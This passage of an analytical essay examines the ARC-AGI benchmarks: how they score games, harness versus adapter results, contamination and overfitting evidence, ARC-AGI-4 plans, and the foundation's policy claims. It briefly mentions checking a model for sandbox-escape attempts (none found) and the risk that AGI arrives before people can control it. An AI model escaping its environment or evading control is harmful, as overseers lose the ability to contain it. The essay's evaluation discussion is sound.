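| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The foundation's summary compared the best score with the standard harness, 62.7%, to the best with the adapter, 99.9%, although the two came from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. Effort makes little difference with the adapter, but with the standard harness the model does worse and costs more as effort falls, because it needs more moves. The model seems to have used much of the extra reasoning to work out again what it had already learned.

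The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of help in July, and it reached 38.3% on the published games. Stored reasoning only helps if the reasoning is good. The standard score measures how well a model performs when it has to choose what to write down, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get.

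OpenAI was not a listed donor either. It changed the foundation's methods by publishing an experiment. That is a healthier way to influence the foundation than donating to it, though few organisations have the staff to do the same.

The new rule did not change the score that started the argument, and the foundation's results page still lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. The page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-6, released eight weeks later, at its adapter score of 99.95%. It lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, which Faisal reports was also an adapter score. The column shows OpenAI's models rising from 8% to almost 100% in one step, although GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%.

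## Measuring progress toward AGI: the aim and the record

Whether a score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 matters depends on what the test measures, and the foundation intends its tests to do more than measure. Its mission statement lists four aims: to measure the gap between people and AI on tasks that people find simple, steer researchers towards the causes of that gap, speed up the development of AGI, and get researchers to share their methods. In late 2025 ARC Prize also listed regulators among the people it hoped to guide, and promised "enduring benchmarks".

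The foundation's aims interfere with each other. A test measures progress best when nobody is trying to raise the score, but the foundation pays people to raise the score because it thinks the methods they find will bring AGI closer.

### Learning efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, given what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. If two people play a card game equally well, one after three rounds and the other after 300, the first seems to be the better learner, unless that person has spent years playing a similar game.

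Chollet also gave a mathematical version of the definition, based on the length of the shortest program that can solve a task. No general method can calculate that length, so the tests approximate the definition with hidden tasks that need only basic concepts and all differ from one another. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers had a practical check that the games were different enough. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

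None of this limits what a model learned before the test. A commercial model has trained on much of the internet and perhaps millions of practice puzzles, and the score isn't adjusted for this training. Two systems with the same score can therefore differ greatly in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The foundation measures efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 by counting moves. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among those who finished that level. To score a level, the foundation divides the baseline by the number of moves the model took and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets (1/2)², or 25%.

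Later levels count more because they require players to combine what they learned earlier. In an invented example, a model matches people on the first level of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves as they do on the next two, and then gets stuck.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
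| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The model earns 2.25 of 15 possible points, so it scores 15% for the game. It would have scored 40% if it had matched people on all three levels. The final score is the average over all the games.

A model that beats the baseline on one level gets extra credit, which can make up for slow play on another, but its score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. The text of the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a maximum of 115% for a level, but the printed formula allows about 132%.

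Weak players score very low under these rules. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as people needed. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, just within that limit, would score about 0.3%.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%." The figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might not finish them all. The designers had to rework any game that fewer than two people finished.

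### The scores so far

The foundation chose the ARC-AGI-2 tasks in a similar way. More than 400 untrained people tested the tasks, with two to ten people trying each one. The tasks took people about five minutes on average, ten times as long as those in ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described a score of 75% as well beyond human level, which makes sense only if the comparison is with an average person rather than the whole group.

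The best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at the chip company Nvidia, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The team trained a fairly small language model on artificial puzzles, then retrained it on each task during the test. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry reached 91.25%, as Faisal reports, and three other teams also passed 85%. Commercial models such as Claude Fable 5 had already reached that range, though on the semi-private tasks.

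Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table shows selected models, with the scores before September coming from earlier versions of the standard harness.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
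| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The spring figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The launch announcement reported 0.26% for frontier AI, while the technical report, dated a month later, reported 0.50% for the best model. By any of these figures, models went from near zero to 99.9% in a little over five months.

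Contest entries improved too, even though they had to run offline. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had also won a small preview contest in 2025, with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its program for that contest learned which moves would change the screen and otherwise explored largely at random.

### Evidence that the tests caught real changes

The foundation's best evidence that it measures progress toward AGI comes from ARC-AGI-1. From 2019 to 2024, companies made language models vastly larger, but the models' scores on the test stayed low. Scores jumped with OpenAI's reasoning models, and according to the foundation, models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. The test therefore separated two kinds of system that differed in more than size, at a time when many other tests rewarded knowledge.

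ARC Prize (2025) credited the benchmark with having "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning systems. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation was claiming that its tests had "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs, including coding agents. The claim to have tracked breakthroughs is easier to defend than the claim to have predicted them. Only six months before o3, Knoop and Chollet were saying that progress had stalled, so the test registered a change that its promoters had not foreseen.

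When top models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That earlier commitment makes it harder to dismiss the foundation's praise for GPT-6 Astra as an interpretation it chose after seeing the results.

Recordings of the games also suggest that Astra worked out the rules. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, tracking objects, positions and planned moves. With the provider adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

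The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The foundation counts only moves, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score. The people had about 20 minutes per game and received a $5 bonus for finishing, but no reward for using fewer moves. For them, trying something was often quicker than working it out. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra used fewer moves than people, but moves are only one of the resources that Chollet's theory covers.

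The scores also track other signs of progress only loosely. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% incredible both for being so good and for being so bad. It was 18 times GPT-5.5's score, but low for a model that OpenAI reported had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The harness explains part of the mismatch, so a low score was not reliable evidence that a model lacked the ability.

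### Evidence that developers aimed at the tests

The foundation itself published some of the best evidence against taking high scores at face value. When it tests a model on the grid puzzles, it sends the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These match the colours in ARC-AGI's published material, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code in training.

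In its report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize concluded that models were "overfitting" to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that they did well partly because they had learned so much about this kind of puzzle. It could not determine whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. Knowing the colour code does not mean that a model knows the hidden answers. A model could pick up the code by accident, since ARC-AGI puzzles are all over the internet.

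Hiding the tasks does not stop a company from training a model on similar ones. The company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles would still be unfamiliar to the model. The winning team in 2025 openly used artificial puzzles, and a commercial developer could do the same on a far larger scale.

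Very small programs give another reason for doubt. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's prize-winning network from 2025 has only 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, yet it solved 45% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-4o had scored 5% on a different set. The small network can't hold a conversation or write a program, so its higher score doesn't show that it is more generally intelligent. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports solving 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network.

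The third-place paper in 2025 described a network of just 76,000 parameters that starts untrained on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set. This result fits Chollet's theory in one respect, since the network solved those puzzles with almost no prior knowledge or practice. But the theory also requires learning across a wide range of tasks, and the tests can't establish that for a program that works only on coloured grids.

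The same caution applies to the contest result of 91.25%. In January 2026 the foundation wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and that solving the tasks efficiently still required new ideas. Teams passed 85% that year, which supports at least the first claim. A high score means more when it comes from a general-purpose model, because people can check whether the model also does well at unrelated work.

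The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to prepare for. It published only 25 games and hid 110 others with mostly different rules. Early experiments supported this approach. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

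A company with enough money can still hire designers to make hundreds of practice games. The foundation promised to discount gains from such targeting "to the extent possible", but it can't inspect a company's training data. The foundation has presented no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, and outsiders can't rule it out.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributed the high scores on the older tests largely to software built around the models, but said that reaching them had also required real breakthroughs. This seems right to me for the grid puzzles, but nothing published so far settles how much each matters for ARC-AGI-3.

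### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation has always planned to replace its tests, but it now has to do so much sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, whereas ARC-AGI-3 lasted about five months before Astra's adapter score. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "enduring benchmarks", unless it refers to the series as a whole.

Faisal reports that the foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. In September the foundation had said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI).

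Invention will be hard to score because a new idea can't be checked against a known answer. An ARC-AGI-3 game has a fixed goal, and the software can detect when a player has reached it. To score invention, the foundation will need either judges or problems on which a new idea leads to a measurable gain.

The plan may also conflict with the principle behind the series. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people don't find invention easy. If ARC-AGI-4 needs exceptional human testers, the foundation will have adopted a higher standard than it began with. It could avoid this by finding small acts of invention that most people can manage.

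The foundation can revise its standard for AGI because it never treated a perfect score as sufficient. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that solving the test would not prove AGI. In January 2026 it described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. By December, the organisers were citing an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a case of AI working through a problem that people had already stated formally. This fits their earlier view that AI does best where it can check its answers. An ARC-AGI-4 with a clear definition of invention would make that view easier to test.

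### Steering research and speeding it up

The foundation has attracted researchers. The two 2026 contests on Kaggle drew 8,466 teams, and the paper track received 708 submissions, up from 90 in 2025 and 47 in 2024. In 2025, four big labs reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they published with new models.

It is less clear that the foundation has changed the direction of research. Chollet has argued that the focus on ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and intelligence. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his charge that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Yet OpenAI and other big labs made the largest gains on his tests, using language models with reasoning added. The contests produced many other ideas, including the tiny networks, but those have not overtaken the labs' approach.

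ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among the goals of the 2026 contest. No one can tell how much the foundation has sped up AGI, because the labs had strong reasons to improve reasoning anyway. Public criticism of the foundation seems to have concentrated on its methods and the name of its test, but the aim is open to a more basic objection. If AGI could be dangerous, reaching it sooner leaves less time to learn how to control it. On that view, a delay of five to ten years would have been a benefit.

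ARC Prize's rationale for its rule on publishing code is mainly about who shares in the technology. It ties the rule to the goal of "ensuring AGI benefits all of humanity". Open methods let outsiders study and improve techniques that would otherwise belong to a few companies. People who might misuse the methods can also get them, and nobody can recall code once it is published.

Openness may spread power less than the foundation hopes. The foundation predicts in its technical report that the best ideas from independent harness research will end up in commercial models. The labs can use whatever contestants publish without publishing anything in return.

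In its founding announcement in January 2025, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not trying to measure AI risk with superhuman exam questions". Separating its work from measuring risk has become harder, because a test of recursive self-improvement would measure an ability that worries many safety researchers, whatever the foundation's reason for building it. When the foundation let Astra write and run its own code during the games, it also checked for attempts to escape the closed environment and found none.

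### Advice to the White House

The foundation has also tried to influence government. In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. After the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan that July, ARC Prize wrote that many of the plan's core ideas "mirror the recommendations" it had submitted. It cited support for open-source AI, research guided by benchmarks, facilities for evaluating models, and American involvement in international standards.

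The claim is weakest on standards. The foundation had recommended that the United States base its international work on open, scientifically validated benchmarks. As evidence that the plan reflected this, it quoted a passage about using America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". The quoted words are about diplomacy and do not mention benchmarks.

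Even a close match would not show that the foundation influenced the plan, because many companies and nonprofits sent in advice and often asked for better testing and support for open-source AI.
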